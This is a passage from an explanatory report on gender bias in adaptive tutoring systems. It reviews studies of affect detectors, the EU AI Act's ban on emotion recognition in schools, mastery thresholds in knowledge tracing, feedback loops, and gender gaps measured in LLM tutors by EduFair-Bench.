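Frustration was harder to detect in girls, whichever group the detector was trained on, so a separate detector for girls would not have helped. Confusion detectors worked better on both groups when they were trained on girls. Bosch and colleagues attribute results of this kind to base rates, since girls supplied more examples of confusion. If boys' share of the observations matched their share of the students, their 1.1% rate of confusion amounts to about eight examples, which is very few to train a detector on.

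Base rates also affect how far a teacher can trust the detector's flags. If the frustration detector had the same error rates for both groups, its flags would be right 25% of the time for girls and 11% for boys. Bosch and colleagues recommend responses that do little harm when the detector is wrong. For example, the game could offer an easier level without telling the student that they seem frustrated.

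#### Missing faces and a guess at gender

In 34% of cases the software could not find the student's face, and the team had to discard the data. The main causes were poor lighting, turned heads, fast movements and hands on faces. Bosch and colleagues give only an overall figure, which could hide a higher failure rate for one gender. If so, a tutor that relied on the camera would respond to that group less often. The AUC would not show this because the test includes only moments with a visible face.

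Logs can fill these gaps. The team's log-based detectors for the same game had an average AUC of 0.569, compared with 0.668 for the face-based ones. Combining the two gave an AUC of 0.637 and could be used in 98% of cases.

The face-reading software also guessed each student's gender, and the researchers kept this guess among the 78 facial features. Variation in the guess over a few seconds was one of the ten features that the boredom detector used most often, although its link with boredom was weak. This variation probably reflects students turning away from the camera, and side-to-side head movement was the strongest sign of boredom. The detector's use of the feature therefore does not show that it treated boredom as a female or male trait. But the typical value of the guess was also available to the detectors, so they could have used gender directly. Developers can easily avoid this risk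 by removing the gender guess.

### Log-based detectors in MATHia

Detectors that use only logs need no camera, but they depend on observers' labels. *Investigating Algorithmic Bias in Affect Detectors with Constructed Categories of Student Identity* (Nasiar, Belitz and colleagues, 2025) describes four such detectors built for the mathematics tutor MATHia. Observers using the BROMP protocol labelled 163 middle-school students in a small city in the north-eastern United States, and the final analysis used 95 of them. The detectors drew on 157 features, such as the number of errors and attempts, mostly from the 20 seconds before each label.

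Students also completed the Twenty Statements Test, in which they answer the question "Who am I?" twenty times in their own words. Thirteen described themselves as boys and 21 as girls. Most did not mention gender and formed a third group. The table shows the AUC for each group.

| Detector | Boys | Girls | Gender not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frustration | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
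| Boredom | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Engaged concentration | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

Nasiar and colleagues counted an AUC difference of 0.1 or more as a disparity, and only confusion detection differed that much between boys and girls. They say such differences indicate which groups to check in larger samples but are not definitive evidence of bias.

Their caution is justified. Observers made about five observations per student, and 13% of these were of confusion. At those rates, 13 boys would be observed confused about nine times, and 21 girls about 14 times. With so few observations of confusion, chance alone would often produce an AUC gap of around 0.1. The true numbers may be even smaller, because the published group sizes add up to 183 students, almost twice as many as the analysis used.

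The comparison also provides little evidence about girls and boys in general, because most of them are in the third group. Those who mention their gender when asked who they are may differ from those who don't. Some gaps between other groups were larger. For instance, the boredom detector had an AUC of 0.56 for students who described themselves as good learners and 0.72 for those who did not mention learning.

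For frustration, AUC was higher for boys, but weighted F1 was higher for girls (0.93 against 0.82). These results may be compatible, because weighted F1 gives most weight to the more common outcome. A detector can therefore score well in a group with little frustration by rarely predicting frustration.

Frustration detectors had an AUC about 0.07 higher for boys than for girls in both MATHia and Physics Playground, although one study used logs and the other used faces. This may be because observers recorded frustration in boys only when it was obvious, and obvious cases are easier to detect. Two small studies cannot establish this, but it is worth testing in a larger one.

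### Attention at a museum exhibit

Researchers also try to infer attention from sensors. *What's Fair is Fair*, by Acosta, Henderson and colleagues, studied attention in visitors aged 10 and 11 at Future Worlds, a touch-screen museum exhibit about sustainability. A webcam recorded their faces, and a Kinect depth camera recorded their posture. Of the 116 visitors, 65 had data complete enough to train the models.

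The team used an eye tracker instead of human labels. Children counted as highly attentive if they spent more than the group median of 3.1% of their playing time looking at the science text and pictures. For an average visit of four minutes, the cutoff was roughly seven seconds. This method avoids observers' prejudices, but it measures only time spent looking at certain parts of the screen, so a fast reader or a child who learned by experimenting with the simulation could count as inattentive.

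The team trained four standard kinds of model, then tried to reduce gender differences by reweighting the training examples. Each arrow in the table goes from the value before reweighting to the value after. ABROCA compares girls with boys.

| Model | AUC, both sensors | ABROCA, both sensors | ABROCA, posture only | ABROCA, face only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.832 → 0.788 | 0.140 → 0.022 | 0.147 → 0.147 | 0.111 → 0.111 |
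| Naive Bayes | 0.730 → 0.777 | 0.183 → 0.106 | 0.126 → 0.126 | 0.203 → 0.203 |
| Decision tree | 0.724 → 0.661 | 0.002 → 0.063 | 0.098 → 0.073 | 0.054 → 0.111 |
| Support vector machine | 0.398 → 0.402 | 0.247 → 0.196 | 0.040 → 0.121 | 0.056 → 0.123 |

Across the twelve models, reweighting lowered ABROCA in four, raised it in four and left it unchanged in four. Acosta and colleagues emphasise the result for the most accurate model, a random forest using both sensors, where reweighting reduced ABROCA by 84% and AUC by only 0.044. In the four models with unchanged ABROCA, AUC also stayed the same to three decimal places. Acosta and colleagues suggest that these methods are robust to the weights, but such exact agreement may mean that the weights had no effect on training.

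A second repair, learned fair representations, re-encodes the data to hide gender while preserving other information. It lowered ABROCA in eight of the twelve models and raised it in four. ABROCA fell from 0.140 to 0.050 for the random forest with both sensors but rose from 0.054 to 0.251 for the face-only decision tree.

#### How much 65 children can show

With only 65 children, chance alone can produce a large ABROCA. Acosta and colleagues also describe ABROCA as the absolute difference between two AUCs, whereas it is usually the area between the two ROC curves. The decision tree's value of 0.002 fits their description better, because with so few children, two ROC curves would hardly ever be that close along their whole length.

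Suppose the values are differences in AUC, and the 65 children divide about evenly by gender and by level of attention. A model as accurate as the random forest, and equally good for girls and boys, would show a gap of 0.14 or more by chance nearly one time in five. Both the original bias and the improvement are therefore uncertain. The 84% reduction is also one of the best of 24 results from the two repairs, and picking the best of many noisy results exaggerates the benefit. The study does show that a repair can help one model and harm another trained on the same children, so developers need to test each model after repairing it.

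The support vector machines would be unsuitable whatever their ABROCA, because with both sensors they did worse than guessing.

### Smartwatches and eye trackers

*Fairness-Aware Multimodal Transformer Modeling for Real-Time Student Attention Estimation* (Fragkiadakis, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) used both video and smartwatch data. The data came from DIPSER, a collection of classroom recordings of 57 students aged 13 to 44. The watches recorded heart rate and arm movements, and experts rated each student's attention every second on a scale from 1 to 5. The team trained the models on data from 39 students, adjusted them on nine and tested them on the last nine. The table gives the average error in points on the attention scale and the difference in error between females and males.

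| Model | Average error | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training average for everyone | 0.312 | – |
| Watch only | 0.313 | 0.068 |
| Video only | 0.287 | 0.022 |
| Watch and video | 0.283 | 0.015 |

Using watch data alone was no more accurate than giving every student the average rating from the training data. The gender gap of 0.068 may therefore show only that one gender's ratings were further from that average. Adding watch data to the video barely improved accuracy, and the gender gap changed from 0.022 to 0.015, which is well within the variation between training runs.

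Fragkiadakis and colleagues then added a penalty for unequal errors to the training. The gap fell from 0.020 to 0.005 among the nine students used to adjust the models, but rose from 0.015 to 0.022 among the nine test students, where it shrank in only four of ten training runs. Results were similar when the students were divided differently. Checking only the students used to adjust the models would have made the gap seem nearly gone.

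The test group had only three males, so one unusual student could change the result. Software had also guessed everyone's gender from the video, and a single wrong guess would affect a third of the male group or more.

Eye trackers record where a student looks and for how long, and many also measure the pupil, which widens with mental effort. Other sensors measure heart rate, skin conductance or the brain's electrical activity. *Enhancing Online Learning by Integrating Biosensors and Multimodal Learning Analytics* (Becerra, Cobos and Lang, 2025) reviews 54 publications on such sensors in online learning. It lists nine eye-tracking studies with a single stated sample size, which had between 10 and 78 students, with a median of 21. The results it lists are overall measures such as accuracy and F1, with no comparison of groups.

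Such samples are far too small to compare girls with boys. The signals are also ambiguous for all learners. The studies reviewed by Becerra and colleagues link a faster heartbeat to stress, physical activity and intense concentration, and a tutor should respond differently to each.

### The EU ban on inferring emotions in education

Schools in the European Union cannot lawfully use most of the camera-based detectors described above, because the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied directly since 2 February 2025, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025).

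The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the law's preamble bases the ban on emotion recognition in education on the systems' limited reliability, the risk that they won't work equally well for different people, and the danger of discrimination. Students are also in a weak position to refuse. The Commission interprets "education" broadly, to include all levels and ages as well as admissions. It interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. Therapeutic systems must be certified medical devices, and safety means protecting life and health, which excludes general monitoring of stress.

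The law lists emotions such as happiness, anger and satisfaction, and excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It does not name boredom, confusion or frustration, but the list only gives examples, and the Commission wants "emotion" read broadly. A webcam system that told a teacher which students were frustrated would therefore almost certainly be illegal.

Log-based detectors are in a different position because the ban covers only inferences from biometric data. The AI Act defines these as personal data that result from technical processing and relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The law firm Freshfields lists facial expressions, body posture and keystroke patterns among the examples. Inferring emotion from the content of a written text is outside the ban. Applied to the data that tutors collect, the rules appear to work as follows:

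| Data used to infer a student's emotion | Banned in EU schools? |
|---|---|
| Face, posture or heart rate | Yes |
| Typing rhythm | Yes |
| Content of what the student writes | No |
| Right and wrong answers, hint requests | Probably not |
| Response times, mouse movements | Unclear |

Answers and hint requests record what a student did in the software, not the student's body or characteristic way of moving. A detector like those in MATHia would therefore probably be legal if it used only these data. Response times and mouse movements are harder to classify because they describe behaviour, and a detailed record of mouse movements resembles a typing pattern. The Commission's guidelines are an interpretation of the law, and courts may interpret it differently.

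## How errors in mastery estimates change the practice students get

A wrong estimate affects a student only when the software or a teacher acts on it. Most adaptive tutors use a mastery estimate to decide when to end practice, a risk score to alert a teacher, or an affect detector to trigger help. Errors in opposite directions harm different people.

| Decision | Estimate too high | Estimate too low |
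|---|---|---|
| Stop practice (mastery) | The student moves on without the skill | The student repeats work they can already do |
| Alert the teacher (risk of failing) | The student gets attention they don't need, and classmates get less | A student who is about to fail gets no help |
| Offer help (frustration) | The tutor interrupts a calm student or sets work that is too easy | A frustrated student struggles on alone |

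Students get less help when a model overrates their mastery, but more when it overrates their risk. If a model is said to "overrate girls", readers therefore need to know whether it overrates their mastery or their risk to tell how it affects the help they get.

One error can also affect several decisions. Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026), in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It*, consider a model that predicts equal success for two groups when one is behind. On average, the tutor then gives that group too little help, sets it exercises that are too hard and ends its practice too early. Alerts sent to people may also favour students who are easy to notice. *Brief but Impactful* (2026), a study of human tutors who support students during online learning, recommends tracking which students nobody has visited.

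### Two groups and one model: an illustration

The numbers in this example are invented. Two groups of students practise adding fractions. In each group, 10% of students have the skill at the start. Students without the skill guess right 20% of the time, and students with it always answer correctly. On each problem, a student without the skill has a 5% chance of learning it in the slow group and a 20% chance in the fast group. A developer fits one BKT model to both groups, gets a shared learning rate of 10%, and sets the mastery threshold at 0.95.

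Because nobody slips, a wrong answer means the student lacked the skill. The estimate drops to zero, and the model's learning step raises it to 0.10. Three right answers then raise it to 0.42, 0.81 and 0.96, so the tutor in effect requires three right answers in a row. Any shared learning rate from 9% to 25% would give the same rule. The table shows what happens to each group until the tutor stops.

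| Group | Model | Right answers needed in a row | Average problems | Students who have the skill at stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Shared | 3 | 18.7 | 90.9% |
| Fast | Shared | 3 | 7.2 | 98.5% |
| Slow | Own learning rate | 4 | 21.3 | 98.1% |
| Fast | Own learning rate | 3 | 7.2 | 98.5% |

The shared model estimates every student's mastery at 0.96 when practice stops, which is too high for the slow group and too low for the fast one. Slow learners spend longer without the skill, so they have more chances to get three answers right by luck. They need still more practice, although they already get more than twice as much as the fast group. Comparing only the amount of practice could therefore make the tutor seem to favour them. When the model uses the slow group's own learning rate, it requires a fourth right answer, and the share of the group who leave without the skill falls from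 9% to 2%.

This applies to girls and boys only where their learning, guess or slip rates differ. Even then, the effect would usually be much smaller, because each gender includes slow and fast learners. If 60% of one gender and 40% of the other were slow learners, 6.0% of the first and 4.5% of the second would leave without the skill under the shared model. A gap of 1.5 percentage points is hard to detect in one class, but it could recur with every skill.

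### When individual parameters help, and when they don't

In *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, Doroudi and Brunskill (2019) studied the same problem with simulated students who also slip. They call an outcome equitable if different groups reach the same level of knowledge, even if one group needs longer. On each problem, slow learners had a 5% chance of learning the skill and fast learners had a 30% chance. Both groups started without the skill and had guess and slip rates of 20%. A BKT model fitted to 200 students drawn from both groups had a learning rate of 9.6%.

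Several stopping rules were applied to 5,000 slow and 5,000 fast learners. Surplus problems are those that students did after learning the skill.

| Stopping rule | Slow learners without the skill | Fast learners without the skill | Surplus problems (slow / fast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared BKT model | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 / 5.1 |
| Each group's true parameters | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 / 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 / 4.4 |
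| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 / 9.8 |

Using each group's own parameters cut the gap from about five percentage points to one. Part of that reduction came from the fast learners. The shared model had given them more practice than a threshold of 0.95 requires, and without that extra practice more of them left without the skill. Even the shared model was far more equitable than giving everyone the same number of problems, which would have required an average of about 46 surplus problems per student to get an equally small gap.

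Corbett and Anderson had seen this pattern in real students when they introduced knowledge tracing in 1994. Weaker students got more practice than stronger ones but still too little, and they did worse on the test than the model predicted. Adjusting the parameters to each student improved the predictions. But in later experiments, weaker students still tended to score lower, even though the model rated nearly everyone as having mastered the material.

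Doroudi and Brunskill suggest that the model may have been wrong about how people learn. BKT assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it. In a second simulation, students improved a little with every problem, as the additive factor model assumes:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ + γi))

Here θ combines the student's ability with the difficulty of the skill, γ is the learning rate and i is the number of problems practised. The average student began with about a 12% chance of answering correctly. To reach 50%, such a student needed 40 problems in the slow group, which had a simulated learning rate of 0.05, and 20 in the fast group, which had a rate of 0.1.

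When a shared BKT model classified a skill as mastered, slow learners had a 49% chance of getting the next problem right and fast learners had a 60% chance. With a separate BKT model for each group, the figures fell to 45% and 56%, so both groups did worse and the gap stayed at 11 points. The fitted slip rates, between 41% and 45%, explain why. At a slip rate of 41%, a student who has the skill should be right only 59% of the time, so the model can't distinguish a half-learned skill from a mastered one with frequent slips.

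Using the additive factor model to decide when to stop brought both groups to about 96%. When Doroudi and Brunskill tried it on the all-or-nothing learners of the first simulation, almost everyone learned the skill, but slow learners did 19 unnecessary problems and fast learners did 10. Pelánek (2018), in *Conceptual Issues in Mastery Criteria*, proposes a model with two thresholds, one for how much knowledge is enough and one for how certain the tutor must be that the student has it. BKT's single number doesn't separate the two.

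### Teaching everything in the fewest exercises

A tutor could satisfy Doroudi and Brunskill's basic definition by giving every student a vast number of exercises. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, build the cost of practice into their definition. Suppose a course has K skills. For a student s and a rule π for choosing exercises and stopping, let L be the expected number of skills learned and T the expected number of exercises. The rule is equitable for that student if

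L(π, s) = K and T(π, s) = the smallest T of any rule that teaches s all K skills

A tutoring system is equitable if no student has to do more exercises than they need, though slow learners may do more than fast ones. No real tutor can meet this standard, because that would require knowing how each student learns before the first exercise. The definition is still useful for comparisons. If two tutors teach the same number of skills, one is at least as equitable as the other if no student needs more exercises with it. But the definition doesn't provide a ranking when one tutor saves time for some students and takes longer for others.

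Standard BKT falls short because its parameters stay the same however a student performs. Tschiatschek and colleagues' variant, B²KT, starts with several possible parameter sets for each student and a probability for each. After every answer, it raises the probability of the sets that predicted the answer well. The mastery estimate is the average of the sets' estimates, weighted by these probabilities.

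Doroudi and Brunskill's slow learners have a 23% chance of getting the second problem right, and their fast learners have a 38% chance. If a new student is equally likely to be either, a right answer raises the probability that the student is a fast learner from 50% to 62%, and a wrong one lowers it to 45%. One answer is weak evidence, but the same parameters apply to all of a student's skills, so the evidence accumulates. The method doesn't require information about the student's gender or membership in any other group.

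The table shows the results for 200 slow and 200 fast simulated learners in a course of 20 skills.

| Parameters the tutor used | Skills learned, slow | Exercises, slow | Skills learned, fast | Exercises, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow learners' | 97.6% | 493 | 99.9% | 184 |
| Fast learners' | 64.2% | 289 | 97.2% | 121 |
| Shared | 94.5% | 467 | 99.7% | 170 |
| B²KT | 96.7% | 493 | 96.7% | 120 |

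B²KT did almost as well as a model given each student's type from the start. In a course with only one skill, it did no better than the shared model because it had too few answers to learn from. The test also favoured B²KT, because the two learning rates it could choose from were exactly the true ones. Students with an in-between rate of 18% learned 94.2% of the skills in 168 exercises with B²KT, compared with 97.8% in 184 exercises with the correct parameters.

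Deep knowledge tracing gives no direct estimate of mastery, so Tschiatschek and colleagues had their tutor choose the exercise that would most increase the average predicted chance of a right answer, and stop when the predictions barely changed. The tutor taught slow learners 8% of the skills and fast learners 10%, because it kept setting exercises on the same skill. The network seemed to have learned only that right answers become more common over time. The study tested one network with default settings and one way of choosing exercises, so it is weak evidence against deep models in general.

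#### Equal AUC, unequal teaching

Tschiatschek and colleagues also constructed a case in which a model predicts both groups' answers about equally well but leads to very different teaching for each group. Students in group 1 guess right 40% of the time and have a 10% chance of learning a skill on each exercise. In group 2, the figures are 20% and 30%.

| Model | Group | AUC | Skills learned | Exercises |
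|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model with similar AUCs | 1 | 0.672 | 28.7% | 61 |
| One model with similar AUCs | 2 | 0.673 | 74.7% | 64 |
| Each group's true model | 1 | 0.739 | 96.1% | 308 |
| Each group's true model | 2 | 0.671 | 96.4% | 105 |

The first model assumes a 65% chance of learning on every exercise, so a single right answer on the second exercise raises its mastery estimate from 0.65 to 0.97 and ends practice. In group 1, that answer is often a guess. Judged by AUC and exercise counts, the model would have seemed to treat the two groups almost alike. The true models would have looked unfair on both measures, although they taught both groups nearly everything. This case shows that equal AUCs can hide unequal teaching, but its parameters are extreme, so it doesn't show how often that happens.

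For the same reason, the nearly equal AUCs for girls and boys in MATHia and Eedi do not show whether both get enough practice. Finding out requires comparing what girls and boys can do after the tutor has moved them on.

### Would a stricter threshold help?

Raising the threshold reduces the number of students who move on too early but gives everyone more practice. How strict a given threshold is depends on the model. In *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models*, Meng, Zhang and Lin (2026) applied 12 thresholds to the output of six models on four sets of student records. In American middle-school mathematics data, a threshold of 0.80 would have let students advance in 89% of cases (each being one student practising one skill) with BKT but only 11% with DKT.

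This is partly because BKT estimates whether the student has the skill, while DKT predicts whether the next answer will be right. At a slip rate of 0.15, a student who certainly has the skill has only an 85% chance of answering correctly, so an accurate prediction for that student would never reach 0.95. A developer who replaced BKT with a deep model and kept the 0.95 threshold could hold back nearly every student.

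Stricter thresholds did not reliably narrow the gap in later performance between students with weak and strong records. When the gap did shrink, it was sometimes because few weaker students had passed. In the most unequal setting, cases from the strongest quarter of students were 3.26 times as likely to reach the threshold as cases from the weakest quarter. Meng and colleagues did not compare girls with boys. They also used existing records, so students who fell short of a threshold could not keep practising until they reached it, as they could in a live tutor.

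In *Using a Randomized Experiment to Compare Mastery Learning Thresholds*, Matayoshi, Cosyn and colleagues tested two mastery rules with real students in ALEKS, an adaptive learning system used mostly in the United States. They assigned some topics at random to a strict or a lenient rule. A student who made no mistakes needed three right answers under the strict rule and two under the lenient one. The strict rule raised the average time on a topic from 5.1 to 6.6 minutes and slightly lowered the share of topics that students mastered, from 80.9% to 78.9%.

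In later tests, students did slightly better on topics they had mastered under the strict rule. After several weeks they answered about 60% of questions correctly, and the strict rule added less than two percentage points. Among students whose first answer on the topic had been wrong, the advantage was larger at first, just over four points, but it faded. Some of the advantage may reflect selection, because slightly fewer students met the strict rule.

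Stopping one or two problems early on a single topic therefore seems to do most students little harm, and struggling students somewhat more. If a model ended practice slightly too early for one gender, the immediate harm would probably be similar in size, but it could grow when later topics build on earlier ones. Matayoshi and colleagues had no demographic data, so they could not test whether girls and boys responded differently.

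### How a tutor's choices correct or enlarge its errors

A mastery threshold corrects underestimates better than overestimates. If the estimate is too low, the tutor sets more problems, and the student's correct answers raise it, as Lena's did. Practice stops when the estimate is too high, so the software gets no further answers that could lower it, and the error can last until a later topic or test exposes it. ALEKS limits this risk by regularly testing students on what they have recently learned.

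An underestimate can also persist if the tutor chooses the difficulty of the problems. *Algorithmic drift in generative adaptive learning* (Kamalov, Sulieman and colleagues, 2026) analyses a tutor that adjusts difficulty until a student appears to get a fixed share of answers right. Suppose the target is 50%, but the software marks 10% of one group's right answers as wrong. Students in that group must actually get about 56% right to appear to get 50%, so the tutor gives them easier problems than their classmates get.

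In the simplest version of the model, students learn only while the difficulty is within a distance ω of their ability. The group stops learning altogether once the share of right answers marked wrong reaches

ε* = 1 − p*/σ(ω)

where p* is the target success rate and σ(ω) is the true success rate at the easy edge of the learning range. With a target of 50% and the paper's value for ω of 0.12, the critical share is about 6%. But that value also means that students learn only while their true success rate is between 47% and 53%, which is implausibly narrow. The mechanism is credible, while the critical share is a poor guide for real classrooms.

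The groups in this study differ in language, not gender, but the same loop could affect girls or boys if, for example, a reading tutor's speech recognition made more errors for one group. Kamalov and colleagues interrupt the loop by occasionally setting a problem slightly above the student's estimated level and raising the estimate if the student solves it. In their simulation this closed the gap, whereas standard methods of trying out other difficulty levels did not.

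A slower feedback loop starts when developers refit the model to records that the tutor has shaped. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes the equivalent problem in software that recommends products or films. Users can respond only to what the system showed them, so its earlier choices affect both the training data and the test data. In a tutor, students who move on from a skill too early leave no further answers on it, and developers who audit the model using the same records may miss the error.

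Refitting can also correct a bias. In the fractions example, slow learners do more problems, so they supply 72% of the answers. A model refitted to these records would probably have a lower learning rate. If the rate fell from 10% to 8%, the tutor would require four right answers in a row after any mistake, and fewer slow learners would leave without the skill. But if many slow learners became discouraged and stopped using the software, their share of the records would shrink, and the refitted model could suit them even less.

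Help from teachers also changes the records. Suppose a risk score flags girls and boys correctly, but the teacher mostly helps the boys, who then pass. The next model could learn that the same warning signs predict failure in girls but not in boys. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (2023) notes that feedback can make the same data predict different outcomes in different groups. A developer who saw only the test results might stop flagging boys because fewer of them failed, and the boys would then lose the help that had enabled them to pass.

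## Tutors built on language models

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to write new text. A tutor built on one doesn't need a mastery threshold or a separate estimate of what the student knows. The conversation so far serves as its record of the student, and each new message combines assessment and teaching. Researchers can't calculate an AUC or check calibration for girls and boys because there is no probability to compare with an outcome.

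Researchers can run a simple counterfactual test on a language model that would be difficult with logs. They give the model the same question or essay twice, change "female student" to "male student" in the prompt (the written instructions), and see whether the teaching changes. The test detects a response to the label, but not to the differences in confidence, reading or help-seeking that real girls and boys may bring.

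The gender label may come from a teacher's prompt or from school records. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) point out in *Marked Pedagogies* that schools may connect feedback tools to learning management systems that hold detailed student information. Without a label, the model may infer gender from a name or from the student's writing.

Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested the last possibility in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to guess the gender of the students who wrote about 5,600 American school essays, and let it answer "uncertain". It guessed for about 8% of the essays, and about 92% of those guesses were right. These guesses give a low estimate of what the model encodes about gender, since it might respond to clues too weak for an explicit guess. When it scored the essays from 1 to 6 in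 a separate session, its average error was only about 0.06 points larger for girls.

### The design of EduFair-Bench

The most detailed test of gender in tutoring conversations is *EduFair-Bench*, by Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026). It uses 907 questions in mathematics, 500 in physics and 500 in chemistry. The student in every conversation is another language model, Llama 3.1 8B, instructed to act as a struggling, unmotivated pupil in grade 8 or 9 who makes mistakes and often asks for the answer. Each conversation lasts at most ten turns.

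Two of the five tutors, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, are small general-purpose models. A third, TutorRL-7B, is Qwen2.5-7B after further training that rewarded good teaching. DeepSeek-R1-70B is a larger model trained to reason. GPT-5-mini, a commercial model, received only 30% of the questions because of its cost.

Zhao and colleagues conveyed gender in three ways:

- Openly: the tutor's prompt describes, for example, "a Grade 9 female student". The simulated student's prompt does not mention gender.
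- By name: the tutor learns only that the student is called Michael, Jessica, Wei or Ji-Yoon.
- In conflict: both prompts state a gender, and the two statements either match or contradict each other.

A further language model then judged every tutor message on five behaviours:

- Answer leakage: the tutor gives away an answer or step that the student should have worked out.
- Scaffolding: the tutor asks a specific sub-question and leaves the student to answer it.
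- Next step: the message ends with a task that requires thought.
- Tone: the tutor softens a correction instead of bluntly rejecting the answer.
- Mistake recognition: the tutor responds to the student's actual mistake.

Tone and mistake recognition count only when the student has just made a mistake. In one chemistry conversation, the student guesses "supercritical". The tutor supplies the full term, "supercritical fluid", asks why it has that name, and then gives the reason. Human annotators marked this as leakage without scaffolding, but the judge model counted the question as scaffolding. Over 180 messages, agreement between the judge and the annotators, where 1 is perfect, was 0.79 for scaffolding and next steps and 0.87 to 1.00 for the other behaviours.

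### What the effect size measures

For each question, Zhao and colleagues subtracted the rate of a behaviour in one gender's conversation from the rate in the other's. They ranked these differences by size, ignoring the sign, and calculated the rank-biserial correlation:

r = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋)

W₊ is the sum of the ranks of the positive differences, and W₋ is the sum for the negative ones. If four questions give differences of +0.5, +0.3, −0.2 and +0.1, the ranks are 4, 3, 2 and 1, so W₊ is 8, W₋ is 2 and r is 0.6. r ranges from −1 to 1, and Zhao and colleagues treat 0.10 in either direction as large enough to matter in practice.

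A high r doesn't always mean a big difference in teaching, because questions with no difference add nothing to either sum. Suppose a tutor treats girls and boys identically on 480 of 500 questions, and on the other 20 it favours girls 15 times and boys 5 times. If those differences are similar in size, r is about 0.5, even though 96% of the questions showed no difference.

Most of the published results are averages of the absolute value of r, which chance inflates just as it inflates ABROCA. Even if a tutor treated both genders alike, the average would be about 0.04 with 500 questions and about 0.075 with 150, the number GPT-5-mini received in each of physics and chemistry. Ties would raise both figures.

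### Gender gaps by tutor and subject

The table shows the average size of r across the five behaviours. In each cell, the first number comes from the open label and the second from names that differ in gender but not in ethnicity.

| Tutor | Mathematics | Chemistry | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.041 / 0.108 | 0.071 / 0.052 | 0.058 / 0.141 |
| Qwen | 0.060 / 0.059 | 0.113 / 0.079 | 0.187 / 0.141 |
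| TutorRL | 0.101 / 0.075 | 0.036 / 0.049 | 0.142 / 0.106 |
| DeepSeek | 0.041 / 0.083 | 0.022 / 0.035 | 0.032 / 0.118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.070 / 0.085 | 0.098 / 0.114 | 0.193 / 0.115 |

With the open label, most of the gaps in mathematics and chemistry are close to what chance would produce. The physics gaps for Qwen, TutorRL and GPT-5-mini are larger. Names produced an average gap of 0.091, about the same as labels (0.084), but the study used only four names, so a reaction to "Jessica" in particular could be mistaken for a reaction to girls. Names that differed in ethnicity but not in gender, such as Michael and Wei, produced almost as large an average gap (0.085). Zhao and colleagues do not report running the same prompt twice, which would show how much of either gap is due to chance.

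The signed results for physics, with the open label, show which behaviours differed.

| Tutor | Leakage | Scaffolding | Next step | Tone | Mistake recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +0.005 | −0.049 | −0.049 | −0.099 | −0.089 |
| Qwen | +0.012 | +0.082 | +0.034 | −0.512 | −0.296 |
| TutorRL | +0.040 | +0.116 | +0.060 | +0.203 | −0.293 |
| DeepSeek | −0.035 | +0.038 | +0.016 | +0.022 | −0.051 |
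| GPT-5-mini | −0.244 | −0.226 | +0.121 | +0.110 | −0.262 |

All five tutors recognised mistakes less often for the same gender, three of them by a wide margin. Zhao and colleagues don't state which gender a negative r disfavours. It may be girls, since they list "female" before "male" throughout, but that is a guess. The tutors' tone showed no such pattern. Qwen was blunter towards one gender in physics and towards the other in chemistry, where its r was +0.248.

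Readers can't tell from the published confidence intervals which of these results exceed chance. In the gender table, every interval extends from the estimate by 0.10 plus two fifths of the estimate's size, up to a maximum of 0.28, whether the tutor answered 150 questions or 907. Bootstrap intervals, which come from redrawing the questions at random, normally get wider when there are fewer questions. The intervals in the table exclude zero whenever r is above about 0.17, which is true of ten of the 75 gender results, seven of them in physics. An r near 0.29 is still unlikely to be chance unless the tutor behaved differently on fewer than about 50 questions, so the results for mistake recognition are worth testing again.

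#### When the two prompts disagree

In the third condition, 11 of the 15 combinations of tutor and subject had larger gaps when the prompts contradicted each other. The average gap rose from 0.114 to 0.159, and Qwen's gap in mathematics rose from 0.073 to 0.238. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the tutor's handling of gender is a major source of the bias.

Unless the pattern is due to chance, the simulated student must also have contributed. Suppose telling the tutor that the student is a girl raises scaffolding by two points, and telling the simulated student that it is a girl lowers it by three. These effects partly cancel when the prompts match, leaving a gap of one point between girls and boys, but add up to a five-point gap when the prompts contradict each other. If only the tutor's prompt had an effect, the gap would be two points in both cases. So the simulated student probably behaved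 differently depending on the gender in its prompt, and part of the measured gap is the tutor's response to that behaviour.

### Capability, training and other groups

Zhao and colleagues found no clear link between a tutor's capability and its fairness. Llama was the most consistent across all the groups they tested. They call it the smallest model, but Qwen and TutorRL are slightly smaller. For gender alone, the much larger DeepSeek had the smallest average gap with the open label (0.032), and GPT-5-mini and Qwen had the largest (0.120). Five tutors are too few to rule out a link, but a school can't assume a more capable model will treat girls and boys more equally.

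Training a Qwen model to teach better, which produced TutorRL, narrowed the gender gap in chemistry (from 0.113 to 0.036) and physics (from 0.187 to 0.142) but widened it in mathematics (from 0.060 to 0.101). In physics, the strong gender difference in tone shrank and changed direction, while the difference in mistake recognition stayed the same. Averaged over all the student characteristics in the study, training reduced the tone gap in physics from 0.294 to 0.163 and increased the gap in mistake recognition from 0.150 to 0.212.

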